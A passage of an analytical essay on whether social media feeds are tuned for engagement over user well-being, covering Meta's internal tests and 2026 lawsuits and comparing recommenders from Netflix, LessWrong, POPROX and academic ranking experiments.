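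Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that Facebook had never made a change to the news feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no power over decisions. His first point may be true of Facebook's final approvals, but the team wrote in its summary that it tried a weaker version because sessions fell.

This is the clearest public case of a company that had a better feed by its own survey measure and chose a worse one to preserve use. The evidence would be stronger if the article said how far sessions fell, because refusing to lose 0.05% of sessions shows more indifference to users than refusing to lose 5%. Jeff Horwitz, who co-wrote the 2021 article, later suggested that Facebook would accept very little loss of use. Harvard Magazine (2024) quotes him as saying that giving up 0.1% of daily use for a 30% reduction in misinformation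 was "dead on arrival", and that this was not a theoretical example. He was summarizing what he had learned as a journalist, not reporting a test result. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so if revenue fell in proportion to use, a 0.1% loss would have cost about $86 million a year.

The survey also asked users about a post's effect on the world, not on themselves. Someone may think a post is bad for the world and still be glad to have read it. The experiment therefore shows more about Facebook's willingness to serve society than about its willingness to serve each user's well-being.

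The decision may have been bad even for Facebook. Its quality holdout had shown that use can rise when a feed gets worse and then fall over two years, so sessions lost in a short test might have come back. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says it is hard to persuade anyone that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. He adds that nobody really knows what will be good in two years. Jonathan Stray says in the same interview that smaller companies can't run such long experiments and that large ones don't share the results. A manager may therefore turn down a better feed partly because they don't know how it would affect the company.

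Facebook also showed it could change its feed quickly that month. Days after the US presidential election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of reducing harmful content, said Facebook had never planned to make it permanent.

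Concerns other than use also affected these decisions. Employees had also developed a tool to notify people who had interacted with false news and another to demote posts that attract hateful comments. Roose and colleagues' sources said that policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second because they would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that the first tool had worked less well than hoped and that the second could punish publishers for what their readers wrote. If the sources are right, executives held the tools back because they feared a political backlash, which a company could fear even if it earned nothing from engagement.

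### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook went further with political posts. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), the company's public log of the changes, begins that February with tests on a small percentage of users in four countries. In August, Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on predictions of whether someone would comment on or share a political post, and more on predictions of negative feedback.

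The announcement understated the change. According to an internal document that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Cunningham and colleagues also cite, Facebook stopped using these predictions to promote such posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, which quotes the newspaper's report at length, adds that people used Facebook less as a result and that the company apparently thought the change was worthwhile anyway. In May 2022 Meta said that people who had the changes reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable. It applied the changes worldwide that July.

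Meta kept a change that reduced use but that users said improved their feeds. The loss was probably limited, because politics was a small part of the feed. Meta put it at 6% of posts in 2020 and 3% later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Unlike Stepanov's 2020 proposal, the change also didn't apply to all content.

Facebook could do this with what it already knew. Some of its researchers had argued for years that the platform should make posts spread less easily. Backstrom said the reason for the change was that, for sensitive subjects, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. But staff had said much the same in 2019, and the main change since then was in the pressure on the company. By the five tests, a quick improvement by known methods suggests that the earlier obstacle was an incentive.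 Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop said that they also rank political and health content differently.

A company can also sacrifice use without helping its users, as Meta did next. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board were tired of constant accusations of political bias, according to The Wall Street Journal. They chose the most drastic of several options, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible. An internal presentation had warned that most users wanted as much political content as they were getting or more, and objected mainly to divisiveness and misinformation. After the change, views of established news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and charitable donations through Facebook fell. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. Meta abandoned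 the approach by the end of June 2022.

Meta said it undertook the effort because people wanted to see less politics but still be able to find it if they chose. Its own research was more precise, separating hostile political content from political content in general. Meta still chose the cruder remedy of reducing political content in general, largely to protect its reputation.

The reduction in news lasted longer. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by 21 restaurants, shops, sports leagues and other non-news pages, and attributes a decline in the visibility of news to Facebook's ranking. Meta changed course again in January 2025. According to its *Our approach to political content*, it will treat political content more like other content and may recommend it from accounts people don't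 follow. Meta could show more political content without going back to ranking it by comments and shares, but the episode shows how easily a company can reverse a voluntary improvement when the political pressure changes.

### Hidden like counts and break reminders

Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues, who took these results from a Meta statement and a newspaper report, give no figure for any loss of use.

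In May 2021, Meta gave people the option to hide reaction counts on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2021). According to its internal figures, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. If everyone who hides the counts gets the average benefit, the opt-in version reduces negative comparison by about 0.01% across all users, and the default version by 0.7%.

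The choice of default therefore cut the benefit by a factor of about fifty. But the other 65% turned the counts back on, which takes some effort, so most people apparently wanted to see them. Since hiding the counts produced no measured gain in general well-being, a company that cared only about its users could reasonably have left the choice to them. The case is therefore only weak evidence that Meta sacrificed its users' well-being.

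Testimony about Instagram's break reminder is more damaging. About two teenagers in a thousand used the reminder (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). A former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, that the company rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of the effect on its core metrics. Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested using breaks to find out who keeps watching only on impulse. A default reminder would have given Meta that information about millions of teenagers, whether or not it made them feel better.

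### Meta's study of people who left

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. The project, called Mercury, became public in November 2025 through a court filing by a law firm representing American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Reuters' account in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025).

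The school districts allege that Meta then stopped the research, said internally that negative media coverage had tainted the findings, and later told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They quote a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour.

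Stone said Meta had ended the study because its method was flawed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reports that he called it a pilot which showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that Meta had designed the study to overcome such expectation effects, that the pilot was meant to test the design, and that the design did not work.

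Expectations are a real problem in this kind of research, because participants know whether they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do even if they don't. The same objection applies to the academic experiments by Allcott and colleagues. But if people who think Facebook is bad for them report a larger benefit from leaving, that could be because they expected one or because they were right about Facebook. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by giving randomly chosen participants different information about what to expect, or by recording something like sleep. If Meta had wanted to know the answer, it had reason to try another design after the pilot failed.

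On the other hand, Meta took part in Allcott and colleagues' much larger experiment that same year, which also found a benefit from leaving Facebook. A company determined to hide all such evidence would be unlikely to help produce it. But that experiment covered only adults, and an average for Facebook users wouldn't show how Instagram affects teenage girls. Neither study shows what a better ranking formula would do.

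### What Meta's surveys of bad experiences showed

Meta had much less doubt about specific harms. TRIPS, its seven-day survey of bad experiences, covered Facebook and Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 document about using such surveys to compare products with each other and with competitors. Researchers at the University of Southern California have since replicated many of the results with their own surveys.

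Arturo Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. In August 2026, he testified about the company's internal research. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he had seen several studies in which users, including teenagers, described harmful content and negative feelings. He said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that dealt with such problems, and that Meta almost always chose use and revenue over safety. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company knew about the risks to teenagers, tried to reduce them and didn't deceive the public.

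In both accounts, Meta knew about bad experiences, and the main difference is over whether it did enough. Béjar knew the company well, but he left in 2021 and had been criticising it publicly since 2023. At least some changes helped, such as those that made bullying on Instagram less severe. Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* reports that the school districts also accuse Meta of designing safety tools for teenagers in ways that ensured few would use them, and of blocking tests of stricter features that might slow growth. Another report from the August trial, AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026), quotes a witness making a similar charge. Meta calls its safety tools "broadly effective".

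### The trials of 2026

Thousands of people, school districts and governments have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. They claim that the companies knowingly designed their apps to be addictive, with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and that this contributed to anxiety, depression and suicide among young people. The companies deny these claims.

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had joined Instagram at nine, brought the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) describes how her lawyer confronted Zuckerberg with an internal review when he testified in February. The review estimated that more than four million children under 13 were using Instagram in 2015, though Meta says its products are for people over 13. Zuckerberg replied that many children lie about their age and that Meta had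 developed ways of detecting them over time. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million. Meta has appealed.

A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before in a case about teenagers' mental health and the sexual exploitation of children, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). That verdict led to a $375 million penalty. In August a court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion in New Mexico* reports a separate $25 billion penalty in October, which Meta says it will appeal. That case concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, so it has little bearing on whether feeds harm young people.

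The federal trial in Oakland where Béjar testified ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states had brought claims, and Meta settled on 26 August for $16.68 billion (Jones, 2026, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*). The agreement covers 47 states and requires new safety measures for children (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*).

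Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. Two teenagers, identified as S.J. and K.D.B., had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta also settled with both, reaching the second settlement on 30 October, so only Snap is still expected to face trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

### What a verdict establishes

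The Los Angeles jury found it more likely than not that Meta and YouTube had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had contributed substantially to the harm one woman suffered. The jurors heard sworn witnesses and saw internal documents, so their conclusion that executives knew about the danger deserves some weight, but it remains provisional while Meta appeals.

Lawyers chose K.G.M.'s case from thousands, so the verdict isn't an estimate of how feeds affect people in general and is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments. The New Mexico cases depended on state consumer-protection law, under which a company can be liable for misleading the public regardless of the size of the harm.

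The Los Angeles jury also didn't have to decide whether anyone knows how to rank for well-being. The plaintiffs concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which engineers know how to remove. If the jury was right, Meta and YouTube could have made their apps safer and didn't, though they might still have been unable to choose better videos.

A settlement establishes less than a verdict, because Meta could have settled while believing that it would probably win. AFP reported that a loss in Oakland could have cost Meta $200 billion. A company that saw an 8% chance of that penalty would lose about as much on average by going to trial as by settling for $16.68 billion. The settlement still changes Meta's incentives, because it equals more than a quarter of the company's 2025 net income, which was about $60 billion according to Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty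 for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

### Which decisions become public

Documents from leaks and lawsuits are a biased sample of companies' decisions. Haugen copied the files she thought mattered, journalists wrote about the most striking ones, and lawyers quote whatever helps their clients. Stone accuses the school districts of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Companies have the opposite bias, because they publish the improvements that turned out well for them.

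Suppose a company has faced 200 choices between a better feed and more use, and that outsiders are five times as likely to hear about its refusals:

| Decision | Number | Share that becomes public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted less use | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Refused the better feed | 50 | 50% | 25 |

The company refused in 25% of all cases but in 63% of the publicly known ones. Nobody knows the real figures for Meta, so counting its known refusals doesn't show how often it refuses.

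Selection matters less when asking whether a company ever knew of a better feed and turned it down, because one authentic record is enough to show that, unless missing context would reverse its meaning. The summary of the "bad for the world" tests meets this standard fairly well, since it includes both the benefit and the reason for trying something weaker. Stepanov's memo does too, though it gives only her account of what Zuckerberg said. The Mercury filing is weaker evidence because the lawyers suing Meta chose the quotations and Meta disputes what the study found.

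The documents also contain far more about Meta than about its rivals. TikTok or X may have made worse decisions that nobody has leaked, or may never have tested a better feed. To learn how much use a company will give up to benefit its users, an outsider would need a record of every test it ran over some period, including the unremarkable ones. The record would have to show how each test affected survey answers and sessions, and what the company decided afterward.

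## Do recommenders built under other incentives do better?

Meta depends on advertising, so its records can't show how well it would have served people if it had earned its money another way. Netflix earns most of its money from subscriptions. Some universities and non-profit groups run recommenders without selling anything, and researchers can use browser extensions to re-rank a commercial feed without receiving any of its income. But each of these builders also differs from Meta in ways unrelated to incentives.

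### What Netflix's recommendations are worth

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations differently. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

Netflix recommends titles that people are already inclined to watch, so they might have watched a recommended title anyway. To account for this, the researchers modeled what people choose each day. In the model, a person watches one of about 7,000 titles or nothing, and the chance of choosing a title depends on their viewing history, plus a bonus if the homepage recommends it. They fitted the model to data from two million American users, estimating the bonus from differences in what the system showed to otherwise similar people. To check the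 model, they ran an experiment that randomly changed how often Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

| Recommendations | Engagement compared with the current system |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| Popular titles, without personalisation | −12% |
| A personalised method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

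By these estimates, the older method provided three-quarters of the gain over random recommendations. Random recommendations would probably do even worse if people couldn't also search for titles or use the "continue watching" row, which stayed the same in every scenario.

TedSanders, the Netflix engineer in the 2019 forum thread, was certain that people prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random draw. The estimates support him as far as viewing goes, but Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. A recommendation might save someone a long search, help them learn that an unfamiliar film is good, or get them to start a new series when they had meant to go to bed. All three would increase viewing, and the model represents them all with the same bonus.

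The researchers also compared people who received a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't. They found that 51.3% of the difference in their chances of watching it arose because Netflix had picked people who were more likely to watch anyway. Another 41.9% arose because the recommendation had an unusually large effect on the people Netflix picked, and only 6.8% came from the effect it would have on anyone. Netflix is therefore good at finding people who will respond to a recommendation. Some respond because the title is just what they wanted, and others may respond because they find it hard to resist.

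A subscription doesn't remove this uncertainty. Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement and variety as good proxies for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both are associated with long-term satisfaction and retention. Netflix could learn more about how valuable its recommendations are to users by randomly assigning people to different recommenders and asking them the next day whether they were glad they had watched.

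Even if Netflix users were happier with their evenings than Facebook users, Netflix's subscription model might not be the reason. Netflix offers professionally made films and series, while Facebook chooses among posts by friends, strangers and publishers who compete for attention. Netflix also sells advertising on its cheaper plan, so its incentives aren't purely those of a subscription company.

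### Clickbait on a site without advertising

LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, is run by a non-profit. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, a post by someone who worked on the project, describes a trial of Recombee, a commercial recommendation service. The system learned from whether people clicked on a post, whether they scrolled to the comments, and whether they voted.

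A randomly chosen test group had a click rate 20–30% higher than the control group's. But when the team looked at the recommendations, it found that the system was getting those extra clicks by recommending the most clickbait-like posts, such as one called "If you weren't such an idiot...". The system favored these posts because the team had set it to optimize for clicks, even though nobody was trying to sell advertising against those clicks.

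Votes might have worked as an easy way to survey users, but people seldom voted. More votes of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because voters seemed to favour clickbait at least as much as other posts and voted much less on older posts.

The team therefore adjusted the system by hand. It stopped the same few posts from coming up repeatedly, and required 50% of recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be newer. The click rate fell, but the developer thought the change was obviously right.

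The initial failure supports the capability explanation, since a builder with no advertising income still got a clickbait feed. The team's response gives some support to the incentive explanation, because it improved the feed with a crude rule as soon as it noticed the problem, and willingly gave up the clicks. A large company could also set limits by hand when it sees its system promoting the wrong things.

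The evidence of improvement is weak, though. The team judged the recommendations by click rates and by looking through them, and the developer gave them 7 out of 10 for quality and 6 for personalisation. A few people who know a small forum's posts well can judge a list this way, but nobody could do the same for YouTube's recommendations. A rule favouring older essays also wouldn't help someone who wants today's news.

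### A news service with too few clicks

Four American universities built the news service POPROX for research, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Since January 2025 it has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it was to build a decent recommender from published research.

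The new service had too little data on its own readers to train a model, so the researchers trained one on MIND, a public dataset of news readers' clicks, and applied it to their own articles. The Associated Press labels its articles differently from MIND, so the model had to rely on headlines, without much of the other information. Higley and colleagues suspect that it favours some topics over others and makes poor recommendations for people with several unrelated interests.

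They then asked subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. Subscribers can change their ratings at any time. Higley and colleagues found no research papers on news recommendation that used interests declared this way, so they devised their own method. Their system treats a short description of each topic as if it were a headline. It scores articles by how closely they resemble topics the reader likes, subtracts a score for resemblance to topics the reader dislikes, and merges the result with the ranking based on clicks.

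The researchers still had to decide how to weight declared interests against clicks, the same problem as choosing w in the video app. They also worried that readers who got exactly what they asked for might miss important news. Public broadcasters can face this conflict too, because some news organisations' licences require them to serve a public interest defined in law. The POPROX team judges the results largely by what it calls "taste-testing" the recommendations, and isn't entirely satisfied with that.

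POPROX shows that good intentions and expertise aren't enough to build a good recommender quickly. But its most basic problem was a lack of data on its own readers, which Meta and YouTube have in abundance for their users. POPROX also struggled to balance what readers click against what they say they want. That is better evidence of a capability limit, because more click data wouldn't settle how much clicks should count. The case study also can't show whether POPROX's readers are better off than those of a commercial newsletter.

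POPROX also needs to keep people engaged, because researchers can run experiments on it only if enough subscribers stay and keep opening the newsletter. Higley and colleagues say this exposes the platform to pressures similar to those on commercial products.

### Ranking by the values people choose

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on clicks by asking people what kind of feed they want and having a language model find posts that fit. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) does this with 19 values from a widely used psychological theory, including caring, achievement, power, tradition and pleasure.

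For each post, a language model gives every value a score from 0, if the post doesn't support it, to 6, if the post expresses it strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

score = sum over all values of (user's weight × post's score)

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post thanking a nurse might score 6 for caring and 0 for the other two, for a total of 6. A colleague's post about a prize might score 1 for caring, 6 for achievement and 1 for power, for a total of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The post about the nurse ranks first, and a post that scores only for power ranks last.

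The language model was reasonably good at scoring posts. Its scores differed from the average of several human ratings by 0.95 points on average, while an individual human's scores differed from the average of the other humans' by 1.07.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own feed on X. One used X's order, and the other ranked posts by a value that was important to the person according to a questionnaire. They identified the version ranked by that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the second, 250 people used sliders to set how much each value counted in the ranking, then tried to pick out the resulting feed. They succeeded in 63.4% of trials overall, 72.6% if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, and half of those guesses were right, they recognised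 their own settings in only about 27% of trials.

Recognition is a modest test, because someone may recognize the feed with more posts about caring and still prefer the other one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the new feeds and X's (0.06, where 1 means the same order), and concluded that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But the correlation doesn't show that the new feeds were better, only that they were very different from X's, since shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation near zero.

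*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) went further by asking people whether they approved of the posts they saw. When an interview helped people describe the feed they wanted, they approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feed. Overall, people preferred the interview feed to the baseline, but did not significantly prefer a feed they had specified in a structured form. If that result holds up, part of the capability limit is that people need help saying what they want, and a conversation may give them enough help.

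These studies were short, and participants judged the result just after describing their ideal feed, so they may have wanted to see an improvement. In *Alexandria* (2025), 257 people could re-rank their feeds by values they chose from a library, but had only ten minutes to adjust their choices and use the feed. Longer experiments are needed to find out whether people keep using such settings and whether their lives go better.

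### Five algorithms over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues changed the feeds that people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X in their desktop browsers. They chose three of the five algorithms through a competition and added two of their own:

- "Uprank Bridging" raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
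- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also lowered insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
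- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, matched to the person's interests.

The table compares all five algorithms combined with the platforms' usual ranking.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political parties | −0.027 SD |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
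| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The algorithms slightly reduced hostility, which four of the five were designed to do, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" worsened experience the most, by 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that these algorithms may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced hostility by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening experience.

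This supports the capability explanation to some extent. Dozens of researchers with no advertising to sell tried to improve the feed, and users said the changes made it a little worse. But in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers acknowledge that they had no real cycle of user testing. A commercial team would probably have tested early versions, found out what people disliked and tried again. The organisers were also trying to reduce political hostility, and a feed can do that without making its users happier.

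The well-being result is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 3,739 people completed the final survey. With that many responses, and before any adjustment for people's earlier answers, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful gain.

The organisers expect such an algorithm to reduce hostility more if a platform adopts it, partly because they couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. By the same reasoning, it would also worsen people's experiences more. If the algorithms reached only 40% of what participants saw, and effects grow in proportion to exposure, full exposure would reduce hostility by about 0.07 SD and worsen experiences by about 0.10 SD.

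The increase in time on X doesn't fit easily with a simple account based on incentives. If X wanted only to maximise time spent, it had missed a change that would have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that use still fell on the other two platforms. He speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that a calmer one made people stay longer, while Facebook and Reddit hadn't reached that point. The organisers say they don't know the reason. Total use across the three platforms fell by only about 15 seconds a day, but the algorithms also didn't give people a feed they liked better.

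### When a kinder feed made people feel worse

Two other experiments suggest that the way a builder removes hostile content matters. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that people on X temporarily felt less anger and sadness when they saw fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party during a ten-day experiment. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts of all kinds for six weeks, users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse.

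The second experiment offers some clues about why. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Most of the toxic political posts whose side could be identified came from the participant's own side, so the extension was often hiding posts by people's allies. Participants who had posts hidden were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed, which makes it less likely that they felt worse because they knew what the researchers were doing. Symptoms were still elevated at a follow-up twelve weeks after the start.

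If this result holds up, it is the clearest example so far of a well-meaning builder harming people with a feed that seemed better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting people decide whether to read them, or intervening less in posts from friends than in those from influencers and institutions. An ideal ranker would have to distinguish angry posts that are unwelcome insults from those that are part of a friend's life, which a classifier can't do from the text alone.

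### What outsiders can't reach

Piccardi and colleagues point out that if a platform selects posts for engagement, a browser extension may have only highly engaging posts to rearrange. The company's incentives still constrain the extension's builder, because the company's ranking has already discarded most of the alternatives.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. X selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. Suppose an outsider and the company both have a survey model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers. The outsider chooses the best 35 of the 50 posts that X has selected, while the company chooses the best 35 of 3,500. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the average gains over a random choice from the same posts are

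outsider: 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 SD

company: 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 SD

The company gains more than five times as much as the outsider from the same knowledge. The outsider's disadvantage is probably greater in practice, since posts that have passed the same engagement filter may be more alike than posts in general. The calculation also leaves out the company's other data about its users, such as years of viewing history.

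Three of the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge partly avoided the problem by adding new posts. But researchers who add posts need a supply of suitable ones, and may have little information about which ones a particular person would like. "Add News" could draw on 95 news sources, but it couldn't search everything a person's friends had written.

Outsiders also have to find volunteers. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that recruiting through social media ads cost the Prosocial Ranking Challenge $50–90 per installation, so the organisers turned to about a dozen market research companies. They offered people $10 to keep the extension for five or six months. In the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and everyone had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. People who accept such an offer may respond to a new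 feed differently from teenagers who use only their phones.

Random assignment makes the comparison within each sample fair, but the volunteers may still be atypical, and researchers still lack the company's data. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now working on GreenEarth, open-source software for recommenders on Bluesky and related apps. It should let them choose posts without relying on a commercial platform's ranking.

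### An experiment inside Facebook

A collaboration between academics and Meta employees could avoid most of these problems. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, the researchers describe a plan to make Facebook's feed respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. The team included people from Toronto, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, Stanford, KAIST in South Korea, and non-profit groups.

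According to WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, the researchers would spend three months repeatedly asking participants about positive experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends and getting good advice. They would then model how the answers varied with the sources and topics in each person's feed. Finally, they would repeat the experiment, using the model to choose content that should lead to better answers.

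The researchers can compare people whose feeds had different amounts of, say, family news or celebrity gossip, so they don't have to trace an answer to a single post. Those comparisons could mislead if people with more supportive families also see more family news. The second round would test for this, because a model that had only learned such differences wouldn't improve people's answers when Facebook used it to choose posts.

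Meta was contributing money and engineers, but the academics had secured the right to publish their results and, if the project stopped, to explain why. If the experiment succeeded, it would show that a company can steer a feed using survey answers that come in slowly. Meta would still decide whether to use the method for everyone. No results seem to be public yet, so the project so far shows only that Meta agreed to try.

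### Changing the rules for existing platforms

Governments can also change the incentives of the companies that already have the data and engineers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like). A chronological feed is an obvious way to comply.

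This gives users an alternative but doesn't require companies to improve the feed most people see. KGI objects to presenting people with a choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones, because a platform could instead personalise its feed for long-term value to users. Chronological feeds had mixed results in the 2020 election experiments, which supports this objection. Stray and colleagues cite a more recent experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which switching people between the two kinds of feed had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but didn't change hostility between parties.

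The number of people who choose the alternative feed wouldn't show whether the law had made users better off. Even if 1% of users switched and each gained 0.05 standard deviations (SD) in well-being, the average across all users would rise by only 0.0005 SD. As with written requests, measuring the benefit would require a randomised test.

The Act can also make a harmful design expensive. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, partly over whether their designs encourage addictive use. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Horwitz had concluded that Facebook wouldn't give up 0.1% of daily use for a large reduction in misinformation. A 5% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of 0.3% of a year's revenue. If revenue falls in proportion to use, that is three times the cost of losing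 0.1% of use. A company might then accept a change it had previously rejected if it thought the change would satisfy the Commission.

In 2024 New York and California passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Researchers could learn a good deal about how feeds affect young people from laws like these, by comparing those just under 18 with those just over it, before and after the rules take effect. The comparison would be less reliable if many teenagers lied about their age. The results would also depend on what feed the companies offered instead. If it were a dull chronological one, teenagers might move to another app, and researchers still wouldn't know what a better personalised feed could have done for them.

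KGI's expert group has proposed a US rule that deals more directly with what companies choose to find out. Platforms would have to continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. A company would then find it harder to ignore or hide the long-run effects of its feed. Because return visits alone can mislead, regulators would also need companies to ask people in both groups of each experiment how their lives were going, and to publish how many answered.
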